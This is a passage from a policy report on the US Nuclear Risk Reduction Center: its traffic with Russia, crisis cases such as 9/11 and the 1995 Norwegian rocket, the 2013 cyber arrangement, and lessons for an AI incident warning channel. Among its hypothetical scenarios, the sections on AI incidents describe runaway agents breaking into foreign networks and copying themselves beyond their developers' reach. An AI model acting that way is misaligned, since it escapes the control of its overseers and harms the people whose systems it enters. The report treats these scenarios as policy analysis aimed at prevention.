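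About 70 percent of the messages in 2022 were incoming. Most of this imbalance comes from the two agreements on conventional forces in Europe, under which the center sent only 91 notifications. Under New START, the United States sent more messages than it received. The watch officers' daily work is therefore largely reading and distributing other governments' messages.

Traffic fell by more than a third between 2019 and 2021. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, which removed about 1,000 messages a year, and the pandemic reduced other exchanges. The figures stop just before Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and ended most of the remaining nuclear traffic.

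These figures do not seem to include the test calls. A test every two hours adds up to 4,380 a year, but the center counted 12 service and miscellaneous messages in 2022. The staff may therefore have more contact with Moscow through tests than through notifications.

### Why routine messages matter

Most of these messages are routine, and they give the officers practice in checking a format, translating a text and finding the right reader. They also use the whole chain, whereas a test call checks only the line and the people at each end. If an agency has changed its telephone number, a routine notice might reveal the problem before an urgent one does.

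Leaders also don't have to decide whether to send each routine message, because the notifications are, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them, "in essence preauthorized". An officer who receives a correct launch notice from the Air Force does not have to ask the secretary of state whether to tell Russia about the test. In a tense week, that question could easily turn into an argument about whether Russia deserved the information.

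Routine communication without constant supervision by senior officials may be the hardest habit to reproduce with China. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to it, but they hope that experience with predictable exchanges would make Beijing more comfortable. If it did not, a Chinese watch officer might receive an American warning at once and still need permission from several superiors before replying.

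Staff who regularly handle ordinary notices can also recognize an unusual one more easily. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a special crisis notification for the five nuclear powers. It would be rare, and the system would flag it on arrival so that officials in the receiving government would begin urgent consultations. An AI channel could use the same kind of flag.

The case for routine traffic is plausible, but it rests mainly on the judgment of people who have worked with the center or support it. Regular drills could provide much of the same practice. Treaty notifications have an advantage over drills because someone in the receiving government wants the contents. Military planners, for example, had reason to care whether the New START data arrived. A line reserved for AI disasters might carry only tests for years, and an official looking for savings could reasonably question the need for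 night staff.

Governments could keep an AI channel in regular use by exchanging updated contact lists, reports on past incidents or notices of planned exercises. They would have to choose subjects that both sides found useful, or each would soon file the other's messages without using them.

### What an AI channel could copy

The center's methods for authenticating messages would need little change for AI warnings. A government that receives a warning about a runaway system must know that another government sent it, especially when criminals can use AI to produce convincing forgeries. A permanent watch would be just as useful, since an AI system can cause trouble at any hour. The duty officer could confirm the sender, arrange a translation and telephone the right people without understanding the system, though some of those people would need technical expertise.

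AI warnings could also use agreed formats, as the Center's messages do, but with different contents. Frightened officials would then not have to invent a message, and they would be less likely to omit basic facts, such as the time of discovery and a contact for questions. Governments could also authorize some AI warnings in advance, as they do with launch notices.

The Air Force chooses the date of a missile test, so it can complete the notice days ahead. Under New START, each government could count its own weapons before it reported a change. AI incidents are harder to report accurately because they are unplanned, and the first account may be wrong. A company might first report that an agent has entered one outside network, then find two days later that the agent has entered 30.

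Warning of an AI incident instead of a planned launch would affect nearly every step of the center's procedure. The agency drafting the message may need facts held by a company, and a watch officer would find it harder to check how serious an event is than whether a message meets a 24-hour deadline. Officials can clear a launch notice well before the launch, but they would have to clear an AI warning while the incident was still developing. The deadline would have to run from the discovery of the incident, and people may disagree about when a suspicion became firm enough to count as discovery.

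A format for AI warnings would therefore have to let the sender answer "unknown" and correct earlier messages. A launch notice rarely needs a follow-up, even if the sender cancels the launch, because the missile stays in its silo. But silence after an AI warning could mean either that the sender has contained the system or that the people dealing with it have lost track of it.

A memorandum that American and Russian negotiators completed in December 2000 would have required one notice before each covered launch and another within 48 hours after it, as Alberque and colleagues describe. Russia refused to implement it while the United States pursued missile defense with NATO in Europe. After an AI incident, a government could report what it knew in a first message and state when it would send a second. The second would be due at that time even if investigators had learned nothing new.

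## How the line has performed in crises and after treaties ended

The American and Russian centers exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov report, but their public record includes only one unscheduled message in an emergency. There may have been others, since the messages are confidential. Supporters of the centers base much of their argument on the contrast between that case, which went well, and a Norwegian rocket launch in 1995, which went badly and for which nobody used the Russian center.

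### The message of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, the hijacked plane that hit the Pentagon cut the usual link between the American and Russian militaries. American forces were moving to DEFCON 3, the middle level on a five-step scale of readiness, and officials worried that Moscow would notice the alert without knowing the reason. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the center to the Russian Ministry of Defense. It gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

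The center could send this message because its line did not run through the Pentagon and someone was on duty at the other end. Hammer writes that only one line to Moscow still worked, but this can only refer to military communications, because Vladimir Putin telephoned President Bush to offer help. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Putin was the first national leader to call.

Nobody outside the two governments knows how much difference the message made. No public evidence shows that Russian commanders were about to misread the alert, or how quickly the message reached them. They could also watch the attacks on television. An American government planning to attack Russia could have sent the same message, so the visible emergency probably did a lot to make it believable. An AI incident may offer no such confirmation, because a power failure caused by a runaway system can look just like one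 caused by military hackers.

A senior official also had to decide to send the message, which the center's daily work does not require. The fixed formats and advance approval that make launch notices quick did not help. An AI line would need a short list of officials who can approve an unscheduled warning at any hour, with deputies in case an attack or power failure makes some of them unreachable.

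### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995 Russia's early warning system detected a Black Brant XII, a research rocket launched from Norway. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, following the established procedure, but the notice never reached the Defense Ministry or the people watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, he and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable equipment for authorizing a nuclear strike.

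Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far, but some specialists are less alarmed. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in a 1997 policy memo, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, that such accounts exaggerate the danger. An alert that brings leaders into a discussion is still several steps short of an order to fire, and a single rocket would be an odd way to begin a full-scale attack. But one warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could disable radars before a larger attack, so Russian officers had some reason to take a single rocket seriously. The incident clearly shows that a warning went astray, but it is much weaker evidence that a nuclear war nearly started.

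Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it "fair to assume" that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had changed their procedure to involve the Russian center. This is plausible because the center belongs to the Defense Ministry, whereas the Norwegian notice had to be passed there from the foreign ministry and apparently wasn't.

But Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the reason for the failure is still unknown, so it is hard to be confident that the center would have prevented it. They rely on Peter Vincent Pry's book *War Scare* (1999) for the details of the lost notice. If a foreign ministry official forgot to forward the notice, the center would have avoided the problem. If someone in the Defense Ministry received it and ignored it, perhaps because research rockets seemed unimportant, a notice sent through the center could have reached the same person. Either way, the center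 would have had to pass the notice to the early warning staff.

The two countries would also have needed a new arrangement, because the 1988 agreement between the United States and Russia did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. The Russian center would probably have made the alert less likely by removing one step at which the notice could get lost, but no one can say that it would have prevented the alert.

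The incident suggests that an AI warning could reach a government without reaching the people who need it. A foreign ministry may acknowledge an American warning within minutes while the people defending the country's networks, who see what looks like an attack, hear nothing about it. In 1995, Russia had to inform only the operators of its early warning system. An AI warning might have to reach a military cyber command, a civilian agency and the operators of a power grid, so there are more points at which it could fail to be passed on.

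Governments could reduce this danger by requiring the counterpart center to acknowledge each warning twice, once when it receives the warning and again when the network defenders have it. Drills could measure the time between the two acknowledgments.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the link in a different way. Putin declared a "special duty regime" for Russia's strategic nuclear forces. The United States kept its alert level unchanged and postponed, then canceled, a test of an intercontinental missile.

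The United States could have gone ahead with the test after giving Moscow 24 hours' notice. It evidently judged that a correct notice might not stop Russia from misreading the launch, although it may also have wanted to show restraint publicly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it postponed another missile test that August, while China was holding military exercises around Taiwan. Washington had a launch notification agreement with Moscow and none with Beijing, yet it made much the same choice in both cases. When tension is high enough, a government may postpone a launch rather than rely on a notice to prevent a misreading. It can't do the same with an AI accident, because it doesn't choose when one happens.

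Routine messages continued through the first year of the war in Ukraine, and Russia sent more New START notifications in 2022 than in any year since 2018. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argue that these messages helped clear up possible misperceptions about the movement of strategic forces.

Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Moscow made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine's defense. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also cites dissatisfaction with how the treaty was being carried out. Moscow's reasons had nothing to do with the communications link, which was working normally.

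Russia then stopped sending its regular updates on missiles, bombers and submarines. In March 2023 the United States said it would no longer share its high-level figures on deployed nuclear weapons. It kept reporting the movement and status of individual weapons until June, hoping to persuade Russia to resume its own updates, but Russia did not.

One-sided AI warnings could still be useful even though this one-sided effort failed. New START data was valuable to the United States mainly as part of an exchange, so the country had less reason to keep sending data without receiving any in return. A warning about a runaway AI system can protect its sender even if the other government never sends one, because it may prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered.

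By December 2023, according to Hammer, Russia was sending only occasional notifications about ballistic missile launches. Officials told him that the total from Russia would probably fall below 10 percent of its 2019 level. Hammer puts the earlier traffic at more than 1,000 messages a year, so the remainder would have been roughly 100 a year, or about two a week. But a State Department official told him that daily technical communications between the two centers had continued unabated, and the Russian side was still staffing its center.

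The line survived, but the loss of data still mattered. William Alberque, then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Hammer that fewer notifications meant a massive reduction in information that helps both sides avoid accidental conflict or an arms race. Gottemoeller said the United States had other ways to follow Russia's forces but had still lost something.

The State Department judged that Russia's deployed warheads at the end of 2025 "likely exceeded" the New START limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. It also had high confidence that Russia had not gone above the treaty's limits on a large scale. The department could not be more exact, partly because of the missing notifications and partly because the two countries had stopped inspecting each other's bases.

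### What the line still carries in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States never replied. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue between their armed forces, suspended since 2021, according to the Associated Press (2026).

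Launch notices continued in both directions. The United States notified Russia before a Minuteman III missile test in November 2025, according to a Kremlin spokesman cited by CGTN (2025). Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the United States did so again before a test on March 3, 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired, and that the launch agreement was working (C4 Defence, 2026). In May, Russia tested its new Sarmat missile, and the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, Space War reported.

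In June Ryabkov told the newspaper Izvestia that arrangements also exist for large strategic exercises, and that hotlines between the two countries remain. The Congressional Research Service reported in November that Russian officials had reiterated their commitment to giving notice of launches and communicating in nuclear crises.

Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials speaking to Russian media. Moscow has an interest in looking responsible while it rejects other nuclear agreements. But Washington would know at once if a claimed notice had never arrived, and could embarrass Moscow by saying so. Claims about particular tests are therefore more persuasive than general assurances that everything works.

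The table summarizes the traffic between the two centers as of November 2026.

| Traffic with Russia | Before the suspension of New START | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New START notifications | About 2,000 a year in both directions | None |
| Missile launch notices | Both sides send them | Both sides still send them |
| Notices of major strategic exercises | An agreement requires them | Russia says the arrangement still exists |
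| Tests of the line | Every two hours | Probably unchanged |
| Ad hoc messages | Possible at any time | Possible at any time |

The center also still serves its other partners, so the Russian figures understate its staff's workload. No yearly count of its messages since 2022 appears to be public.

The link outlasted New START largely because it never depended on the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that neither the center nor the hotline was created as part of a formal treaty. The 1987 and 1988 agreements are separate from New START, so Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting them. An AI line would have the same protection if governments kept it separate from any wider agreement on AI. But if its routine messages were sent under such an agreement, they would stop when the agreement failed, and the staff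 would have little to do except run tests.

Self-interest, as well as the legal separation, probably helped launch notices survive. A government about to launch a missile does not want the other side to mistake the launch for an attack, however bad relations are. It has less reason to report where its bombers are based. AI warnings would probably survive a quarrel for the same reason launch notices did, while exchanges about new models or safety tests would be much easier to cut off.

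Governments would have to set up AI incident warnings before a quarrel began. Russia kept up its existing launch notices in 2023, but when the United States sent it informal arms control proposals that year, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that the situation was "not conducive to the exchange of notifications, even on such key issues". Russia has also resisted outside pressure to widen the practice. In August 2026, the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) carried an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for advance notice of missile and space launches. RT reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the demands legally unsound and said they did not concern Russia.

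The surviving line has not led to broader talks either. On October 20, 2026, Ryabkov said Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti. The two centers can evidently exchange technical messages for years while diplomats make almost no progress. This suggests that an AI line could also survive bad relations, but gives little reason to hope it would improve them.

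### Whether the center reduces the risk of war

Message counts show that the center is reliable, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov say they give a sense of how predictable and timely its work is. It is much harder to tell whether that work makes nuclear war less likely. Nuclear war is so rare that there are almost no cases to compare, and the risk depends on what leaders believe and intend, which outsiders can seldom observe. Gottemoeller and Zhukov take both points from a 2023 report by the National Academies of Sciences.

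The absence of nuclear war since 1988 is only weak evidence that the center works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war would be 2 in 1,000 each year without the center and 1 in 1,000 with it. The chance of getting through the 38 years from 1988 to 2026 without a nuclear war would then be about 93 percent without the center and 96 percent with it, so peace would be likely either way.

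The same assumed reduction would still lower the chance of at least one nuclear war over a century from about 18 percent to about 10 percent. Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up over the long term. A small office could therefore be well worth funding even if it never produced evidence that would convince a skeptic.

The center is one of many things that help prevent nuclear war. Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, describes a path from peace through crisis and conflict to nuclear use. Prudent foreign policy can keep a crisis from starting, and deterrence, negotiation and reassurance can keep one from getting worse. The center contributes mainly to reassurance, which the two governments can also provide in other ways, such as telephone calls between leaders.

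The events of 2022 show especially clearly why the number of messages is a poor measure of safety. The line was working, and Russia's New START notifications rose that year. Yet Bunn cites an estimate by American agencies of a 50 percent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The agencies were worried about a deliberate decision by a leader facing defeat, which no launch notice would have made less likely.

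Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept this limit. They argue that the centers were designed for misunderstandings and should be judged by how well they prevent them. They admit that there is little public evidence of cause and effect, and offer September 11 and the Norwegian rocket as illustrations. They also argue that good communication about harmless actions makes real threats easier to recognize. For example, if Moscow knows that an American missile launch is a test, it has one less alarming event to interpret while working out what Washington intends.

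Skeptics can reply that this sets the standard too low. If governments mainly fear deliberate threats, an office that handles accidents may give them a false sense of security. Gottemoeller and Zhukov themselves ask whether Russia's manipulation of nuclear risk shows that risk reduction as a whole has failed, citing an article by Heather Williams. They also question whether transparency always makes both sides safer, citing work by Jane Vaynman. Knowing where weapons are can reassure a rival, but it can also help the rival plan an attack.

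The Congressional Research Service describes an older complaint about arms control in general, that without strict enforcement the United States may keep its promises while others break theirs. The roughly three months of one-sided New START notices fit this complaint. It applies less well to launch notices, which require little from either country and which both still send.

The skeptics are right that the center's record does not prove it has prevented a war. One successful message in an emergency is thin evidence even for the narrower claim that the center helps with accidents and false alarms. But the skeptics' strongest examples involve deliberate threats, which the center was never meant to stop. The modest case for the center is that accidents and false alarms happen, an explanation sometimes helps, and the line is cheap. Much the same argument supports an AI line, provided its designers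 do not expect it to restrain a government that deliberately uses AI as a weapon.

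## The cyber notifications added in 2013

The center's work on cyber incidents is the closest precedent for AI incident warnings. Like many AI incidents, a cyber incident can begin without notice, cross a border in minutes and leave the victim unsure who caused it. In October 2012 the U.S. State Department published a list of the agreements the center served, none of which dealt with software. In June 2013 the United States and Russia opened the center's communications link to messages about cyber incidents.

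### The arrangement of June 2013

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the arrangement on June 17, 2013, after about two years of talks. It provided for three links between the two governments. The table lists them as the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* described them.

| Link | Who is at each end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
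| Computer emergency teams | US-CERT, a team in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical details about malware that seems to come from the other country |
| Risk reduction centers | The State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defense | Formal inquiries, at any hour, about cyber incidents "of national concern" |
| Senior officials | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Secure voice calls to manage a crisis, over the existing hotline system |

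If malware shut down part of the American power grid and investigators traced it to a server in Moscow, US-CERT could send its Russian counterpart the server's address and a sample of the code. The United States could also use the center to ask formally whether the Russian authorities knew about the activity. If the damage looked like the start of an attack, the White House coordinator could telephone Russia's Security Council.

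Governments use the link between the centers to announce missile tests in advance, and these notices need no reply. A cyber inquiry concerns something that has already happened, perhaps without the other government's knowledge, and is of little use without an answer.

*Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) "authorized the use" of the centers' link for urgent messages that could reduce the risk of misperception and conflict. It did not commit either government to send such messages or to answer them by a deadline, whereas the Vienna Document sets a 48-hour limit for answering questions about unusual military activity.

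A working group on cyber threats first met that November in Washington to discuss how to put the measures into practice. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*, its chairmen were the American cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council. The voice line connects these two posts, so the officials who might have to call each other in a crisis had probably spent two days in meetings together. States setting up an AI channel could also have the officials at each end chair a joint working group, at almost no cost.

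### The message of October 31, 2016

The best-known cyber message went to Moscow eight days before the 2016 US presidential election. American intelligence agencies had reported that Russia was interfering in the campaign by hacking. Hackers had stolen tens of thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, and WikiLeaks was publishing stolen material.

Part of the message read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," according to an unnamed American official quoted by NBC Philadelphia. The United States added that it would hold Russia to those standards. At least one senior adviser had wanted Obama to tell Putin that the United States would treat interference with the vote as an act of war. The message only hinted at such a threat by mentioning the law for armed conflict.

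Obama's message was a text sent through the center's channel, although news reports said he had used the "red phone". The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Russia acknowledged the message the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

It is hard to find any effect on Russia's behavior. At his last year-end news conference, Obama credited an earlier conversation with Putin. DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* reports him saying that he had told Putin in China in early September to "cut it out", and that "we did not see further tampering of the election process". He also conceded that the leaks through WikiLeaks had already occurred, according to WKBW's *Obama: I told Putin 'cut it out' on hacking*.

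A leaked report by the National Security Agency (NSA) later cast doubt on his account. Power Line's *Did Obama tell the truth about Russia’s election meddling?* (2017), a post on a conservative blog, quotes The Intercept's summary of it. The NSA judged that Russian hackers had probably begun sending deceptive emails to 122 addresses at local government organizations on October 31 or November 1. Many of the recipients probably helped manage voter registration. Two other election-related operations had started earlier in October.

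Both accounts could be partly right, because trying to trick an election official is different from changing a vote. Even Power Line saw no reason to think the hackers had altered the voting process. But the leaked report makes it hard to believe that Russia stopped in September.

The timing shows less about the October message. If the emails went out on October 31, the hackers may have sent them before anyone in Moscow had read the warning. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it planned something worse for Election Day and then decided against it.

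A Senate committee later found the US government "not well-postured" to counter the interference and short of policy options, according to The Hill's *Senate report says Obama officials were ‘not well-postured’ to respond*. This criticism concerns the whole American response, but it also suggests why a message alone could do little, even over a link that worked as its designers intended. A reliable link does not make a threat more convincing, and Moscow still had to guess what the United States would do if Russia ignored the warning.

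The exchange also became public quickly. NBC published part of the wording about seven weeks after the message was sent, and officials criticized the exchange to reporters. emptywheel's *Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016), a commentator's blog post, objected that such a line depends on leaders being able to speak frankly without their words ending up in the news. The leak did little harm to an accusation that Washington was willing to defend in public. The risk of a leak would matter much more to a government deciding whether to admit that one of its own AI systems had gone wrong.

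### The SolarWinds notice

The center also handles cyber messages within the OSCE, to which both the United States and Russia belong. The OSCE states adopted their first cyber confidence-building measures in December 2013 and added more in 2016. These voluntary measures encourage governments to name contact points, share information about threats and consult each other when an incident could cause political or military tension.

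Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the center shares data with OSCE partners about who is responsible for cyber intrusions, and that it first used the system to report on the SolarWinds breach. In that breach, hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter the networks of US government agencies and private firms.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov date the notice to fall 2020, citing a May 2023 interview with the center's director, Jody Daniel. That date is hard to reconcile with the public history. The breach became known only in mid-December 2020, and American agencies did not publicly name Russia as the likely source until January 2021. The notice could have been sent in the last days of autumn, but if it dealt with attribution, it probably came later. The date may instead refer to the breach, which was still under way that fall.

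Whatever its exact date, the notice had a different purpose from the 2016 message. The United States was telling a group of governments about an operation it had suffered, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not say whether Russia was among them. An AI channel could be used similarly. If an AI agent were breaking into networks in several countries, those countries could compare what they had seen, even if the government of the country it came from stayed silent.

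### Why governments sent so little

Gottemoeller and Zhukov's appendix combines the US–Russian and OSCE cyber messages in one row of six figures: 4, 4, 14, 1, 2 and 1. It is uncertain which year each figure belongs to, so only the total is safe to use. The total is 26 messages from 2017 to 2022, an average of between four and five a year.

Over the same six years the center handled more than 33,000 other messages, including nearly 12,900 under New START. Fewer than one message in a thousand concerned cyber incidents. The cyber count excludes the October 2016 message, which predates that period, and the separate exchanges between computer emergency teams. The two countries may therefore have shared some technical information that does not appear in the center's figures.

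The center exchanged almost four times as many messages under the two treaties on underground nuclear explosions as it did about cyber incidents, even though cyber incidents were happening constantly and neither the United States nor Russia has carried out a nuclear explosion since the early 1990s. The treaties produced exactly 16 messages every year, or 96 in total. This is probably because the treaty messages follow a fixed routine, while a government has to decide each time whether to send a cyber message.

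The two governments also did not agree on what deserved a message. "National concern" sets no minimum for damage or the number of affected computers, so an official who preferred to wait could always find a reason. Washington and Moscow also had different ideas of what a cyber threat was. Sharikov (2013), in *Cybersecurity in Russian-U.S. Relations*, a policy brief from two months before the arrangement, explains that the United States was mainly concerned about technology and its economy, while Russia was also worried about interference in its sovereign affairs.

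American officials might have asked about malware in a power station, while Russian officials considered a foreign social media campaign just as serious. Obama and Putin's joint statement covered both by referring to threats "to or in the use of" information technology. This broad wording made the statement easier to agree on but gave watch officers no test for what counted as a threat.

An inquiry is awkward to write because the sender may not know who is responsible for the intrusion. A server in Russia may belong to the Russian state, a criminal, or an innocent company whose machine someone else has taken over. The sender has to give enough detail for the recipient to investigate, but that detail may reveal how the sender detected the intrusion. If the recipient is responsible, it can use the message to hide its activity better next time.

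Even a polite question can sound like an accusation, and the 2016 message plainly was an accusation. It went to the Russian Ministry of Defense. In 2018, American prosecutors charged 12 officers of Russian military intelligence, which is under that ministry, with hacking the Democrats. The watch officers in Moscow were therefore passing the complaint to an institution with strong reason to deny it.

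Bad relations must also have discouraged both sides, especially after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But they are only part of the explanation, because launch notices, which involve no accusation, continued through those years and the much worse ones after 2022.

### What would be different with AI

An AI channel would have to carry at least two kinds of message: governments' reports about their own systems, and their questions about intrusions they cannot explain. The cyber record is a good guide to the questions. A government that found an unfamiliar AI agent in its hospitals would still have to work out where it came from, decide how much evidence to reveal, and ask a rival that might be responsible. There is little reason to expect governments to ask such questions more often, or welcome them more, than they did cyber inquiries.

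A government that reports its own runaway system accuses nobody. It also has less trouble with attribution, because it or one of its companies may already know which model is involved and where it was running. Some doubt could remain if thieves had copied the model or a customer abroad was operating it. But the sender would be offering an explanation, as the United States did on September 11, 2001, rather than demanding one.

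None of the center's 26 publicly known cyber messages was a government's report of its own accident, so they provide little evidence about whether governments would report their own AI accidents. The 2013 arrangement did allow such reports in principle. If an American military program had escaped from a test and spread to Russian computers, the United States could have used the link to tell Moscow what the program was and how to stop it. Fear of retaliation might make governments more willing to report an accident, but they would also be admitting responsibility, and the recipient may suspect that the report is a cover story.

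An AI agreement would also lack a duty to report incidents unless negotiators wrote one in. Governments would more readily accept a duty to report their own incidents than a duty to disclose suspicions about the other side, since the former would not force them to reveal what their intelligence agencies had found. The lack of a reporting threshold would recur too, and is probably harder to fix, because governments have even less experience judging which AI incidents are serious than they have with cyber incidents.

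If an AI channel carried as few messages as the cyber link, it would be easier to keep staffed inside an existing center, where watch officers already handle thousands of other messages.

Negotiators should also keep accusations off the AI line as far as possible. If most messages were complaints, the officers receiving them would come to expect complaints, and their superiors might treat an honest warning as part of a dispute. The two governments could agree on separate forms for reporting an incident and for asking about one, and leave accusations to ambassadors or the leaders' hotline.

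## Which AI incidents would call for a warning, and what it would say

States have no agreed definition of an AI incident, whereas American and Russian officers agree on what a missile launch is. An AI incident can involve rented computers in several countries and look like ordinary crime until someone traces it to a model.

Specialists disagree about what "AI incident" means. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which found that existing definitions differed on whether AI has to be the main cause of the harm, whether near misses count, and whether any harm has to occur at all. The phrase "of national concern" in the 2013 cyber arrangement was similarly ambiguous.

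### Events that might qualify

The most likely case is an AI agent that enters computers in the other country without permission. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests this trigger for the 2026 channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This trigger is useful because a system administrator can often tell that an agent got in without permission, even without explaining why the model behaved as it did. But it would also cover minor intrusions, such as an agent guessing a password on a shop's website in Shanghai. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

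Theft of a model's weights is easier to define but awkward to report. The weights are the numbers a company produces by training a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. A theft may cause no immediate damage. The other government could help look for the copy, but its own intelligence service might have taken it. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to theft by third parties and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. A company that has just discovered a theft seldom knows who did it, so applying this rule strictly would delay the warning until investigators had at least a good guess.

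In a loss-of-control incident, a foreign government's help matters most when the system may have copied itself to computers abroad that its developer can't reach. Other governments have little to do if the developer can still cut the power to every machine involved.

Biological or chemical misuse would usually be a police matter too. If a company discovered that its model had given a foreign user expert help with a nerve agent, someone would have to find the user quickly. But it can be hard to show that AI made a difference. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten past incidents, they set aside an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A government that knew of such a plot would presumably still warn its neighbors through the police. An AI channel could add which model gave the help and whether other users could still get it.

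When an AI failure looks like an attack, most of the danger lies in how the other side reacts. The stray autonomous weapon in Ruhl's South China Sea example might damage nothing and still start a fight. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, which is how the 1971 agreement treats nuclear accidents. Gomez and colleagues classed a military targeting case as outside their framework. That exclusion may suit a civilian safety system, but in an American–Chinese agreement it would leave out the incidents most likely to lead to war.

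Other AI harms build up too slowly for an emergency line. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the case of sexualized fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Governments may well want to discuss this, but it doesn't require an immediate alert. Slow harms belong in continuing exchanges of safety knowledge, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, separates from formal notifications of particular incidents.

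### Two tests that states already use

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26. The Soviet Union had not warned other countries. It announced the accident on April 28, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear power station had picked up the fallout.

The convention covers accidents at reactors and in other listed nuclear activities, including those of companies under a state's jurisdiction. The duty to notify begins when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, the release has crossed or may cross a border, and it could have "radiological safety significance" for another state. The government must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also notify the agency itself. It gives the time, place and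 nature of the accident, and adds the cause and expected course as it learns them.

Words such as "likely" and "may" mean that a government can't wait for people abroad to fall ill before it reports an accident. But the convention sets no numerical threshold for "significance", which makes it easier for a government to justify not reporting. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied any accident there, and no state sent a notice. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release. Japan, by contrast, informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the day it began in March 2011, when people around the world were already watching the tsunami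 on television.

The International Health Regulations, which states adopted in 2005, use a short questionnaire. Gomez and colleagues describe them as the most mature system of international incident notification. Officials who learn of a health event consider four questions:

- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS, without using the questionnaire. Officials don't need to confirm the cause first.

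The best-known test of these rules began on December 31, 2019, when the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on a local government website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Unexplained pneumonia in a large, well-connected city looks like an easy case for the questionnaire, so a clearer threshold would probably not have made much difference.

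These cases are too few to show how often states comply, but they do show that outsiders can sometimes expose a failure to report. Fallout sets off detectors abroad, and patients turn up in hospitals. But an AI agent may leave traces only in the computers it enters, and the owners of those computers may not recognize them.

### Thresholds proposed for AI

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, calls for a report within 48 hours of any AI incident that seriously harms or kills more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Officials could check most of this fairly easily after the event, so these thresholds might reduce arguments about which incidents are significant. But $200,000 is a small sum for a large company, so the two states might send each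 other many trivial reports, while the theft of a very dangerous model might go unreported because nobody had used it yet.

Gomez and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of rules that wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has copied its weights but not what the thieves do with them. A hospital they attack months later can see the damage without knowing which model was involved. If the rule requires proof of harm, the developer may have nothing to report until it is too late to prevent the worst. California's law on frontier AI has the same problem because it counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

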